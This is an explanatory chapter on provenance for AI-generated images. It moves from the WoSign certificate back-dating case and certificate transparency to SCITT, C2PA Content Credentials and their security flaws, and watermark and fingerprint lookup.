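On 17 August 2016, GitHub's security team told Google that WoSign, a Chinese certificate issuer, had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. According to *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016), this prompted a public investigation by Google, Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) and outside researchers. One of their findings was that WoSign had back-dated certificates.

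From 1 January 2016, industry rules banned issuers from using SHA-1, an ageing hash function, in new certificates. Some customers still wanted SHA-1 certificates because their older equipment could not handle anything else. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date on or after that day. But the issuer chooses the start date, and the cryptography doesn't tie it to the real time of signing. An issuer could sign a certificate in March 2016 and date it December 2015.

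Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* identifies 62 SHA-1 certificates dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday, and argues that WoSign made them later. Nearly all the other certificates of this type are dated on Chinese working days and timed during office hours, with a dip at lunch, which suggests that WoSign's staff issued them by hand. The times on the 62 are spread over all 24 hours, and Mozilla thought it unlikely that employees had worked around the clock that Sunday. Mozilla noted on its public list of WoSign's failings that the pattern would fit software that changed the date but not the time of day.

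Six of the 62 contained SCTs from outside logs:

| Domain | Date WoSign wrote (China time) | Date of the SCT | Gap in full days |
|---|---|---|---|
| modai.cc | 20 December 2015 | 31 December 2015 | 10 |
| puxbao.com | 20 December 2015 | 31 December 2015 | 11 |
| passport.huayingjuhe.com | 20 December 2015 | 31 December 2015 | 11 |
| yffsc.com | 20 December 2015 | 4 January 2016 | 15 |
| congfubao.com | 20 December 2015 | 5 January 2016 | 15 |
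| my.xbniao.com | 20 December 2015 | 18 January 2016 | 28 |

Mozilla could check whether WoSign was merely slow by comparing these six certificates with all 898 of the same class that WoSign had ever issued with SCTs. In most of them the two dates were less than three hours apart, and outside the six the gap never exceeded 51 hours. The longer delays among the rest fell on one day in July 2016, when WoSign had trouble connecting to Google's logs.

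The SCTs prove that WoSign back-dated all six certificates, but only three of them were made after the SHA-1 ban began. The other three were made on 31 December, when SHA-1 was still allowed, although WoSign's chief executive had told staff to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates at midnight the night before.

These six had SCTs because they belonged to an expensive class of certificate for which Chrome displayed the owner's name, but only if SCTs were included. No browser required SCTs for the other 56, so Mozilla had only circumstantial evidence for those. Many had a counterpart for the same domain, made with a newer hash function in 2016. Mozilla said this might mean that WoSign had issued both on the same day. Two of the 56 were test certificates that researchers at Computest, a security firm, obtained in June 2016 by changing a setting in a request. Both were dated 20 December 2015, which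 suggests that WoSign's software had that date built in.

The most elaborate argument concerned Tyro, an Australian payments company whose SHA-1 certificate expired on 7 June 2016. The next day, a new SHA-1 certificate for Tyro, dated 20 December 2015, appeared in a public log. It came from StartCom, an Israeli issuer that WoSign had bought without telling the browser makers. StartCom's website had been closed for an upgrade on 20 December. The log entry proves only that the certificate existed by 8 June, so Tyro could have ordered it six months early and left it unused. Mozilla considered this less likely because Tyro had always used other issuers and had previously renewed about a month ahead. The certificate also mixed StartCom's old and new formats in a way that Mozilla had seen in only one other certificate, which was also Tyro's.

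### What WoSign admitted

WoSign (2016) admitted in a report of 16 September that it had wrongly issued eight certificates, the six with SCTs and the two that Computest had obtained. It blamed the six on a bug. According to WoSign, customers had placed the orders in time, but problems with payment or paperwork delayed them, and the software then sent an outdated SHA-1 version to the logs along with its replacement. This does not explain why six delayed orders all carry the same Sunday's date. WoSign said that all the other certificates were normal and that customers had come back months later for a newer kind.

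In early October WoSign changed its account and, according to Coclin's *Trust on the Public Web*, admitted to back-dating 64 certificates. The SSL Store's *WoSign and StartCom to be Separated* reports that WoSign back-dated some of them deliberately, most notably Tyro's, with the approval of its chief executive, Richard Wang. SecurityWeek reported that Wang lost his post. The confession confirmed what the circumstantial evidence had suggested, but until then WoSign could plausibly deny everything that an outside clock had not recorded.

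Firefox 51 and Chrome 56 then stopped accepting certificates that WoSign or StartCom issued after 21 October 2016, and Apple rejected new certificates from one of WoSign's main lines. Mozilla's *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017) announced the last step, removing both companies from Firefox's list of issuers.

Firefox would apply Mozilla's cut-off to the date that WoSign itself had written in each certificate, so WoSign could evade it by back-dating again. Mozilla acknowledged this when it proposed the measure, and threatened to immediately stop trusting every certificate from either company if anyone found further back-dating. Whalley describes a stricter rule for Chrome, which accepted the older certificates only if they met its logging requirements or belonged to known customers.

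As one condition for WoSign's return, Mozilla proposed that it enter all its certificates in at least two logs, one run by Google and the other by neither Google, WoSign nor StartCom. This mattered because WoSign ran its own log. An issuer that controls the log can set the SCT's timestamp to match a back-dated certificate, so comparing the two dates would not reveal the back-dating.

Checking the 62 certificates for tampering would have found nothing wrong, because all had valid signatures and nobody had altered them. The same check would miss a generator's back-dated records. If a generator had to get an SCT from an outside log before signing each record, an auditor could look for gaps between the SCT and the record's date, as Mozilla did. If records normally followed their SCTs within seconds, a ten-day gap would be easy to spot.

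### Why issuers submit to the logs

Issuers log their certificates because browsers reject those without SCTs. Chrome has required SCTs for all web certificates issued since the end of April 2018. Mistakes quickly become obvious. In December 2025, as issuers were switching to a new set of logs, *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) counted 16 issuers that had mishandled the change. Visitors to the affected websites saw a warning that their connection was not private.

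No software rejects unlogged pictures the way major browsers reject unlogged certificates. If the generator leaves its picture of the flooded station out of its log, the file still opens on every phone and looks the same. The generator faces no penalty for the omission, and an honest competitor gains no customers by logging everything.

Records for pictures also have to last longer than those for web certificates. A certificate soon expires, and after that hardly anyone needs to prove that it was in a log, so operators can close old logs. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) set 28 February 2026 as the date for Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, to shut down its older logs. In twenty years, someone may still need to prove where a picture came from, and the company that kept the log may no longer exist.

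### SCITT, a log for any signed statement

In June 2026, Birkholz and colleagues published RFC 9943, an architecture that extends the design of certificate logs to signed statements of any kind. It is called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. They wrote it with software in mind, where a statement might list a program's components or report the result of a security test. One proposal uses SCITT to log requests to image generators.

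| Term in SCITT | Web certificates | The flooded station |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Certificate issuer | Generator |
| Signed statement | Certificate | Signed record with the picture's hash and the words "AI-generated" |
| Transparency service | Certificate log | Log of generated pictures |
| Registration policy | Certificate must lead back to a recognised issuer | Record must, for example, name the model |
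| Receipt | SCT, and later an inclusion proof | Signed inclusion proof |
| Relying party | Browser | Viewer, newsroom or platform |

Before registering the record of the flooded station, the transparency service checks the generator's signature and applies its registration policy. It must also record the policy in the log, so that the operator cannot change it secretly, and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the check on any entry.

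The service could improve the labels by rejecting any record that does not say whether AI made the picture. This would catch the deceptive label described earlier, but the service would still accept a false record. According to Birkholz and colleagues, registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. An issuer that discovers a mistake can register a corrected statement about the same picture, and the old one stays in the log.

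The service may release a receipt only after adding the statement to the log, and the receipt contains the inclusion proof, whereas an SCT is only a promise to add the entry. The standard's example proves the inclusion of the last entry in a log of eight with three hashes, which are h₇, h₅₆ and h₁₂₃₄ in the notation used above. Anyone with the service's public key can check a receipt offline, so the operator does not learn who is looking at which picture. An issuer can also register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts.

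A statement's position in the log does not show when the issuer signed it, because issuers may submit statements late or out of order. The service records when it registers each statement, but this helps only if the issuer does not also run the service. The standard also lets a service whose receipt-signing key is stolen roll its log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. An operator that ran both the generator and the service could falsely report a theft to remove a week of embarrassing records. People with receipts from that week could show that the records had existed, but the operator would say that the thief had forged the receipts.

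Birkholz and colleagues recognise that issuers may register some statements and hold back others. They say relying parties should not accept a signed statement unless they can find a receipt from a service they trust. A company that installs software can apply this rule by refusing any update without a receipt. For pictures, the same rule would stop a generator from using a label it had never logged, but it would not help with a picture that has no label unless somebody also refused the picture.

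### Could platforms refuse unlogged pictures?

Most pictures that reach a large audience do so through a few social networks, which could try to check uploads for receipts as browsers check certificates for SCTs. Each check would take very little computing, but the networks would have trouble knowing which pictures ought to have a receipt. Every public web certificate comes from an issuer that is supposed to log it, so a browser can treat a missing SCT as a fault. A picture without a receipt may come from a generator that avoids logging, or from an ordinary phone that has never signed anything.

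A platform could refuse both, but it would then turn away scanned family prints, photographs from older phones and anything a messaging app had recompressed. It would also turn away people who film a crime or a police beating and have good reason not to attach a signed record that could identify them. The companies that issue certificates to camera makers would gain a say in whose photographs could circulate.

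The platform could instead run a detector for AI-generated images and refuse only flagged pictures that have no receipt. Suppose users upload 90 million real photographs and 10 million unlogged generated pictures a day. If the detector catches 95% of the generated pictures and wrongly flags 2% of the real photographs, the platform would refuse 9.5 million generated pictures and 1.8 million real photographs every day. The other 500,000 generated pictures would get through, and viewers might trust them more because they had passed the check.

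A milder rule would be to accept everything and put a notice such as "no record found" next to pictures without a receipt. For years this notice would appear on nearly every photograph, and people would probably learn to ignore it. If they took it seriously, they might dismiss genuine photographs, which is the danger Young and colleagues warn of.

Chrome first required logging only for one expensive class of certificates, as a condition of displaying the owner's name. This was enough to produce the six SCTs that exposed WoSign's back-dating. A platform could similarly begin with paid advertisements. It already has a contract with each advertiser and could require a receipt for every picture in an advertisement, whether a camera or a model made it. This would give generators with commercial customers a reason to log their output, without affecting people who post personal photographs. Someone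 could still post the flooded station as news from a free account.

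## Content Credentials signed by the company that made the image

Content Credentials store the signed record inside the image file, so it travels with the image and nobody else has to keep a copy. Certificate logs and SCITT instead keep signed records in a central place where outsiders can search for them. OpenAI, Google and Adobe all attach Content Credentials and offer software that checks them.

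### Signing the flooded station

C2PA calls the record a manifest. *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of its standard, explains how software builds one. For the picture of the flooded station, the generator's software begins by writing assertions, which are separate statements about the file. One assertion, a list of actions, records that the software created the picture and gives the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", a standard term for content that a trained model produced. Another contains a hash of the picture file.

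The software then writes a claim, a short document that names the software and lists the hash of every assertion. The generator signs the claim. If somebody later changes the source type, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and they cannot update the hash and re-sign the claim without the generator's key. If the software can reach a time-stamping authority, it should send a hash of the signature and add the token that comes back.

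| Part of the manifest | Contents for the flooded station | What exposes a change |
|---|---|---|
| Actions assertion | "Created", with the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" | Its hash in the claim |
| File-hash assertion | Hash of the picture file, without the manifest | Its hash in the claim |
| Claim | Name of the software, list of assertions and their hashes | The generator's signature |
| Signature | The signature and the generator's certificate | A check with the public key |
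| Time-stamp (optional) | 5 May, 10:01 | Nothing, if the replacement is also a genuine token |

The file hash cannot cover the whole file, because the manifest that contains the hash is part of the file. In a JPEG, the software reserves space for the manifest, hashes everything outside that space and then writes the finished manifest into it. C2PA calls the bytes left out of the hash an exclusion range. Since version 2.2, a signer may also exclude the sections where cameras traditionally store details such as the location.

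The signer doesn't vouch for everything in the manifest. The claim lists "created" assertions, which C2PA attributes to the signer, separately from "gathered" assertions, which come from elsewhere, such as text a user typed in. Version 2.3 allows the list of actions to go under either heading. A generator can therefore sign a manifest that calls a picture AI-generated without vouching for that statement, and viewers won't know this unless their software shows which heading the statement was under.

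### When somebody crops the picture

Suppose a designer crops the picture on 6 May in an editing program that supports Content Credentials. The program writes a second manifest, which records that the program opened an existing picture and cropped it. The second manifest contains hashes of the new file and the first manifest. The program also copies the first manifest into the new file, so a viewer receives both.

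The two manifests form a short hash chain. Anyone who edits the first one breaks the link from the second. If the designer had combined several pictures, the second manifest would have contained a hash of each picture's manifest, and the chain would have branched.

After the crop, the file hash in the first manifest no longer matches anything the viewer has. The viewer can still verify the generator's signature, but has to trust the editing program that this manifest belonged to the picture the program opened. C2PA requires the program to check this and record the result. A dishonest editor could take the generator's genuine manifest, attach it to a different picture and sign the result as a crop.

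Editors may also delete assertions from earlier manifests, for example to protect a photographer's privacy. The old signature still verifies because it covers the deleted assertion's hash rather than its content. The new claim must list each deletion, and C2PA prohibits deleting the list of actions or the file hash.

### A chain without neighbours

In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, Ben's certificate was hard to replace because Chloe, a stranger, held a certificate that depended on it. A C2PA manifest links only to earlier versions of the same picture and to the pictures used to make it. The manifest of the flooded station is not connected to the picture the generator made a second earlier, so no other customer holds evidence about it.

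Some kinds of cheating are easier with Content Credentials than with a public log. The generator could sign two manifests for the same file, one with the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" and one with "digitalCapture", the term for a camera picture. It could give the first to a regulator and the second to a newspaper. Both would pass every check, and nobody would notice the contradiction without comparing the two copies. Anyone else with a signing certificate could also remove the manifest and sign a new one that leaves out the picture's earlier history.

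With Content Credentials, no log operator learns who makes which pictures. A viewer can check a manifest offline, as with a SCITT receipt, and the check doesn't depend on a log that may close. But World Privacy Forum, a research group, points out that the file's metadata can include the exact place where somebody made the content, and details about the person.

### Who does what at OpenAI, Google and Adobe

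OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 model in 2024, and has a seat on C2PA's steering committee. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that it had joined C2PA's conformance programme as a generator and previewed a public tool for checking images. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a developer guide, shows the checker reporting "OpenAI OpCo, LLC" as the issuer of the manifest in one example, which makes OpenAI the signer. The guide does not name the company that issued OpenAI's certificate or the one that stamps the time. The checker also reports when OpenAI generated the picture, but the guide doesn't explain whose clock supplies that time.

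Google has described its arrangements in more detail, but only for the Pixel 10 phone and the Google Photos app, not for pictures from its Gemini models. Adobe builds Content Credentials into its Creative Cloud programs, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Golaszewski and colleagues tested a checking tool called Adobe Inspect.

| Role | OpenAI, generated images | Google, Pixel 10 photographs | Adobe, Creative Cloud |
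|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | OpenAI | Google's camera app, with the phone's owner | Adobe's programs, with their user |
| Signer | OpenAI | Google's app, with a key inside the phone | Unclear |
| Certificate issuer | Not named | Google | Unclear |
| Time-stamping authority | Not named | The phone | Unclear |
| Log operator | None needed | None needed | None needed |
| Verifier | OpenAI's checker, or any other C2PA tool | Google Photos, or any other C2PA tool | Adobe Inspect, or any other C2PA tool |

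Anyone with a signed file can check it to see who issued the signer's certificate and who provided the time-stamp. C2PA requires the signer to include its certificate and any intermediate issuers' certificates in the signature, and a time-stamp token comes with the time-stamping authority's certificate. The certificate issuer and the time-stamping authority may be the same outside company. DigiCert (2025), a large certificate company, offers both services for Content Credentials.

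A company that checks its own pictures has some control over what the public learns about them. OpenAI's checker returns "detected" for Content Credentials only if the manifest names OpenAI and records that AI generated the picture. It returns "not detected" for a picture from a competitor's model, even if the manifest is valid. A newsroom that submits a suspicious picture also reveals its interest to OpenAI, and OpenAI excludes these checks from Zero Data Retention, its option for customers who do not want it to keep their data. The newsroom can use somebody else's tool to check the manifest instead.

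### A time-stamp from inside the phone

*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how Google designed the Pixel 10 to sign photographs. A security chip in the phone creates a signing key and stores it so that it is very hard to extract. The phone then proves to Google's certificate servers that its hardware and system are genuine and that a registered app requested the key. Google issues the certificate without asking who owns the phone. Each key signs only one photograph, so nobody can use the key to link an anonymous picture to one that the same person posted under their own name.

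The phone also creates trusted time-stamps itself, using a clock in a protected part of the hardware, separate from the clock the owner can set. The phone synchronises the protected clock when it is online, and the clock keeps running offline as long as the phone stays switched on. Someone who photographs a remote waterfall therefore gets a time-stamp immediately, even though the phone cannot reach an outside authority.

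This prevents the owner from back-dating a photograph by changing the phone's settings, but it provides no check on Google, which wrote the camera app, designed the protected clock and issued the signing certificate. Google has little reason to misdate a customer's photograph. A company that used the same design for images it generated would have more reason to, and its tokens would look as valid as anyone else's. C2PA permits such an arrangement, and it set out a plan to let companies that make signing products obtain their own time-stamping certificates.

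Version 2.3 also places unusual trust in time-stamping keys. It does not require validation software to check whether a time-stamping authority's certificate has been revoked, so revoking the certificate may have no effect on tokens made with a stolen key. Those tokens can also remain valid after the certificate expires, as long as they are dated within its validity period.

Offline devices can instead have an outside token added later. C2PA has allowed this since version 2.1, through an extra manifest that leaves the picture unchanged. If the photographer of the waterfall returned to the city on Thursday and added a token then, it would show that the photograph existed by Thursday, whatever the phone's clock had recorded. But under C2PA, software skips the later token if it finds an acceptable one in the original signature, so an investigator would have to compare the two by hand.

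### The trust list and the conformance programme

Checking software can give a manifest one of three grades. A "well-formed" manifest follows C2PA's rules for its contents. A "valid" one is also unchanged since signing, and its certificate was in date and is not known by the software to be revoked. A "trusted" one also has a certificate that leads back to an issuer on a list the software accepts. C2PA maintains one such list for signing certificates and, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains, a separate one for time-stamping authorities. Checking software should also let users add issuers, so two people can get different grades for the same picture.

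The grade "trusted" therefore concerns the signer's identity. Under C2PA's trust model, viewers use that identity and any other clues to decide for themselves whether the assertions are true. Since version 2.0, the official list has been meant for certificates that identify hardware and software products, not people or organisations.

C2PA can give an issuer on the list an end date. Software then rejects signatures that depend on that issuer if their time-stamp is later than the end date, or if they have no time-stamp and the end date has passed. This is stricter than Mozilla's rule for WoSign, which relied on the dates that WoSign wrote in its own certificates. An issuer could still evade the cut-off by back-dating, but it would need the help of a time-stamping authority unless it ran one itself.

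To get a certificate from an issuer on the official list, a product must go through the conformance programme, which C2PA launched in June 2025. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to the programmes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. According to DigiCert (2026), the product must pass a technical and security evaluation that covers how it protects its keys and manages certificates, and the company must complete a legal process. The programme has two assurance levels so far. Google's Pixel camera app reached the higher one, which requires evidence from the phone's hardware.

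Sources disagree about how closely anyone examines the products. C2PA promises "stringent technical and security requirements" and vetting by an administrator. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk, explains that participants in the first phase would declare their own compliance, because auditing was complicated and C2PA wanted to start quickly. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification still rested largely on such declarations, that nobody examined a product's source code or tested how it worked, and that there were no security requirements for software that checks credentials. They studied version 0.1 of the programme, which may have become stricter since. DigiCert's description is more recent, but DigiCert sells the certificates.

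Even a strict evaluation of this kind would not show that the company labels all its pictures or describes them truthfully.

### What the 2026 security analysis found

Golaszewski and colleagues, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency, analysed version 2.2 of the standard, several checking tools and the conformance programme. They did part of this analysis formally, using a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. A researcher describes the messages each party sends and what one party sees when everything appears to have gone well. The program then searches for every essentially different way this could have happened, assuming that an attacker can intercept and change messages but cannot break the cryptography. If any of these is an attack, the protocol has a flaw.

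C2PA makes two security promises, that software can detect changes to the manifest and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The team added three goals that they consider essential:

- the signer and the checking software should agree on the time-stamp
- different tools should reach the same verdict on the same manifest
- software should detect a change anywhere in the file

They concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five. Their summary illustrates the flaws with individual altered or expired files. These examples show that the attacks work, but not how often anyone uses them.

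**Replaceable time-stamps.** The formal analysis found that the signer and the checking software can end up with different times. Suppose that in October somebody removes the May token from the picture of the flooded station and sends the same signature to another authority on C2PA's list. The new token is valid because nothing in the signed data refers to the old one, and software now reports an October date. An honest authority only certifies the current time, so an outsider can make a picture look newer but not older. An outsider could still present a real photograph of last year's flood as this week's. To make a picture look older, a forger needs a dishonest authority, and a generator that runs its own authority can supply one.

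The forger has to carry out this attack before the signing certificate expires, because software rejects a manifest whose token is dated after that. Once the certificate has expired, the same rule lets a vandal make a genuine picture fail by giving it a new token. Someone who has both the original and the altered copy should go by the earlier token, since a signature that existed at the earlier date also existed at the later one, but most viewers have only one copy.

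Golaszewski and colleagues recommend putting time-stamp evidence inside the signed data, where nobody can replace it without invalidating the signature. C2PA already lets the signer state a time there. But that time comes from the signer's own clock, and checking software may ignore it.

If a manifest has no information about whether its signing certificate has been revoked, software may check with the certificate issuer online but does not have to. Tools still accepted some revoked certificates, including one that Nikon had revoked months earlier. C2PA made the online check optional to protect privacy, because a query can reveal which picture someone is examining. The Pixel 10 uses a separate certificate for each photograph, so a query would identify a single photograph.

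Software could protect privacy by downloading the issuer's complete list of revoked certificates, so that the issuer would not learn which one was being checked. Golaszewski and colleagues favour this, but C2PA forbids signing software to use such lists, arguing that they take too long to download and are too large to put in a manifest. The strength of that argument depends on how companies use their keys. A generator with a few dozen certificates would need only a short list, whereas a flaw in a phone model that uses a new certificate for every photograph could add millions of entries at once.

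**Excluded bytes.** The Pixel 10 Pro puts a photograph's location in an exclusion range, which the signature doesn't cover. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one photograph, and a certified checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. C2PA supports exclusion ranges partly so that people can remove private details later. Under its standard, the signer isn't responsible for a location stored outside the manifest, but a viewer who sees the location next to a valid signature is unlikely to know this. If a generator also excluded the location, somebody could add the coordinates of a real railway station to the picture of the flooded station, and the signature would still verify.

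Arizona's Secretary of State took part in a pilot of Content Credentials. One of its images passed the checks in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A time-stamp is supposed to keep the manifest valid after the certificate expires, but it doesn't if the token is missing or comes from an authority that the software does not accept.

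The same image could pass in one tool and fail in another, and tools could disagree about whether AI had made it. The team blames loose rules, the lack of code review, and missing information, such as which version of the standard the signer used.

Golaszewski and colleagues say in their summary that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but they don't list which ones. One is probably a new field in which signers can state the version they used. The field is optional, and C2PA describes it as purely informational. Version 2.3 still leaves the time-stamp outside the signed data, makes the online revocation check optional and permits exclusion ranges. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

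### Disowning a picture by reporting a stolen key

The rules for stolen keys exist to protect signers from thieves, but a generator could also use them to disown a picture it really made. Suppose the picture of the flooded station has caused a panic by 12 May, and the generator reports its key as stolen to its certificate issuer. The issuer revokes the certificate and publishes a revocation date. Software that checks revocation is meant to reject any signature whose time-stamp is later than that date.

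The outcome depends on the date the issuer publishes and on what the generator put in the manifest on 5 May. Besides the time-stamp, the generator should have included a signed statement from the issuer that the certificate was good that day.

| Manifest of the flooded station | Revocation dated 12 May | Revocation dated 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| No time-stamp | Rejected | Rejected |
| Time-stamp of 5 May | Accepted | Rejected |
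| Time-stamp of 5 May and the issuer's statement | Accepted | Accepted, unless the software also checks online |

Software that skips the revocation check accepts the picture in every case, so one newsroom may see the label as valid while another sees it as rejected.

Version 2.3 could make disowning a picture even easier than the table suggests. As worded, its online check also requires the time-stamp to fall within the period that the issuer's answer covers, which is usually a few days. Software that followed this literally in August would reject a picture time-stamped in May, even if the revocation was dated June. This is probably a drafting mistake, since it would defeat one of the main purposes of time-stamps.

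A generator that wants to be able to disown its pictures can leave out the time-stamp, which C2PA encourages but does not require. If a picture does have a time-stamp, the generator has to persuade the certificate issuer to date the revocation before the picture. The issuer can't easily investigate, because a key can leak without leaving any trace on the issuer's systems. The rules may not allow the issuer to wait for proof either. IPTC, a standards body for news media that keeps a separate list of verified news publishers, requires issuers to revoke a certificate whenever the holder reports mishandling the key. That is sensible if the report is honest, since a thief could go on signing while the issuer investigated.

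The main deterrent is the damage to other pictures. If the generator makes ten million pictures a day and signs them all with one key, revoking it from 5 May would also discredit about 70 million others from the following week. Customers who had relied on those labels would complain, and journalists would ask about the theft. If the generator changed keys every hour, disowning the picture of the flooded station would discredit about 400,000 others. If it used a new key for each picture, as the Pixel 10 does, it could disown that one alone. Few people would believe that a thief had stolen a key that signed a single picture, but checking software would report only that the certificate was revoked.

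The company's own checker could then support its story. OpenAI's, for example, counts Content Credentials as detected only if the manifest is valid or trusted. If it checks revocation, its result would change to "not detected" once the certificate was revoked. A watermark in the picture might still point to the company. A newsroom that expected a dispute could also save the file on 6 May, along with the issuer's signed confirmation that the certificate was good, and get an outside time-stamp for both. It could then prove that the company's signature was in circulation before anyone had reported a theft, but the company could still reply that it had only discovered the theft later.

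## Finding the record after a file has lost its label

Most people who come across the picture of the flooded station will have a screenshot or a recompressed copy, which has usually lost its manifest and no longer matches the hash in the record. If the generator keeps a log, the picture's entry is still there, but searching the log for the copy's hash won't find it.

C2PA calls the exact file hash a hard binding. Its standard also allows soft bindings, which can connect an altered copy with its record. A soft binding is either a fingerprint, which software computes from how the picture looks, or a watermark that carries the record's number. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports that C2PA's list of recognised methods had 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints in September 2026.

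### How often platforms keep the label

A platform can read a picture's signed manifest at upload, show viewers an AI label and then discard the manifest. A visible label therefore doesn't mean the manifest is still in the file.

In 2025 the online publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new items, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Some failures occurred because not every platform reads every type of label. Meta's image generator marks its pictures with an ordinary metadata field. IPTC, which maintains that field, says Instagram recognised some of these pictures but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

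Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested both the visible labels and the files. In September 2026 they uploaded 17 photorealistic files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and, for videos only, YouTube. A day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram did best, with 14 of 17, and X did worst, with 7 of 17. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals, so the platforms missed or ignored many of them. The result is better than Indicator's, but the two tests used different tools and platforms. YouTube also missed an OpenAI video in September, after labelling everything from OpenAI in March.

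The team then downloaded the posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone. Only those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers can read survived, including Google's SynthID watermark. TikTok added its own signed labels to the downloads, but these record TikTok's decision to label the post and do not replace the generator's manifest.

### Searching by fingerprint

For the picture of the flooded station, a fingerprint search would work like this:

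1. Before releasing the picture, the generator's software computes its fingerprint and stores it in a registry, next to the number of the log entry.
2. A week later, a newsroom submits its copy to the registry.
3. The registry's software computes the copy's fingerprint and compares it with every fingerprint it holds. With PDQ, a 256-bit fingerprint from Meta, it counts the bits that differ.
4. If the closest entry differs by less than a set threshold, the registry returns the record.
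5. The newsroom checks the record's signature and, if it can get the registered picture, compares the two by eye.

The last step matters because a fingerprint is designed to ignore small changes. If somebody altered a station sign in the picture, the registry would still return the record of the original.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 21 image fingerprints on a registry of 98,985 product photographs. They altered 2,000 of the registered pictures in 35 ways, from light compression to collage, and set each fingerprint's threshold so that about one in ten million comparisons between unrelated pictures would count as a match. The best method found the right original for 75.5% of the altered copies, but its makers trained it on data licensed only for non-commercial research. The best method a company could freely adopt found 65.0%, and PDQ found 49.5%.

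Nearly all the methods worked after compression and resizing. Cropping was harder, and PDQ failed completely when only the middle 70% of each side remained. Screenshots that included other material around the picture were harder still. The best method ranked the right original first only 18% of the time, and the best freely usable one did so 4% of the time. Cutting the picture out of the screenshot before searching should help, since the difficulty arises because the registered picture fills only part of the image.

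### False matches in a registry of a billion pictures

Each search compares one picture with every entry, so even a tiny error rate adds up. If p is the probability that an unrelated entry matches by accident, and N is the number of entries, a search produces Np false matches on average. With a rate of one in a billion and a billion entries, that is one false match per search. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one is

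1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ = 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63

A generator that makes ten million pictures a day would reach a billion entries in 100 days. At the same error rate, the registry would develop as follows:

| Age of registry | Entries | False matches per search, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 days | 100 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 days | 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
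| 1 year | 3.65 billion | 3.65 | 97% |

These figures apply when somebody searches for a picture that is not in the registry, such as a photograph of a real flood. A false match would attach an AI-generated picture's record to that photograph. Even at the first day's 1% chance, a platform that checked 90 million real photographs would wrongly match about 900,000 of them.

To keep the chance at 1% after a year, the generator would need an error rate of about three in a trillion. The strictest rate that Kazempourradi and colleagues could measure was one in 100 million, which would give ten false matches per search in a registry of a billion. A stricter rate also means missing more genuine copies. When they tightened it from one in ten million to one in 100 million, the share of genuine copies found by one of the freely usable methods fell from 61.2% to 57.1%.

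In practice the comparisons are not independent, because many pictures resemble one another. Customers often ask for several versions of the same scene, and a real photograph that resembles one version may match them all. For a given average number of false matches per search, this concentrates the false matches in fewer searches, so the chance of at least one is below 63%. But the average also rises, because lookalikes match far more often than unrelated pictures.

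The catalogue of product photographs contained many near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones, and Kazempourradi and colleagues removed them before their main test. When they kept the near-copies and allowed false matches in 1% of searches, none of the ten methods they compared found more than 24% of the altered copies. Comparing the fine details of two pictures did not solve the problem, because near-copies share those details too.

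### A watermark that carries a record number

A watermark can lead to one specific record. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) explains that the data hidden in a watermark is usually an identifier for looking up information stored elsewhere. The generator picks a number for the flooded station, hides it in the pixels and puts the same number in the signed record. A newsroom later sends its copy to a detector, which reads the number and fetches the record from the generator's store.

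The generator has to add the watermark before it computes the file hash, because the watermark changes the pixels. The number in the watermark therefore cannot be that hash. The generator should also compute any fingerprint after adding the watermark. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that watermarking changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their originals.

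TrustMark, a freely licensed watermark for images, hides 100 bits, of which 61 hold the number and 35 help correct errors. One version recovered every number after ordinary JPEG compression. But after a picture was cropped to the middle 70% of its width and height, only about 60% of the bits were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In tests that tried four variants of each image, TrustMark's detector also reported a valid number in 5.9% to 15.3% of images without a watermark, depending on the version. This happens because the error correction can turn random bits into a valid number. A tool that reports only "watermark found" would therefore often be wrong. Looking up the number removes most of this risk. A 61-bit number has about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possible values, so if the generator has assigned a billion of them at random, a random false reading has about one chance in 2.3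 billion of matching a record.

Short watermarks lack this advantage. AudioSeal, which performed well on sound recordings, carries 16 bits, enough for 65,536 numbers. A generator making ten million clips a day would use them all in less than ten minutes, and after that one number would point to several records.

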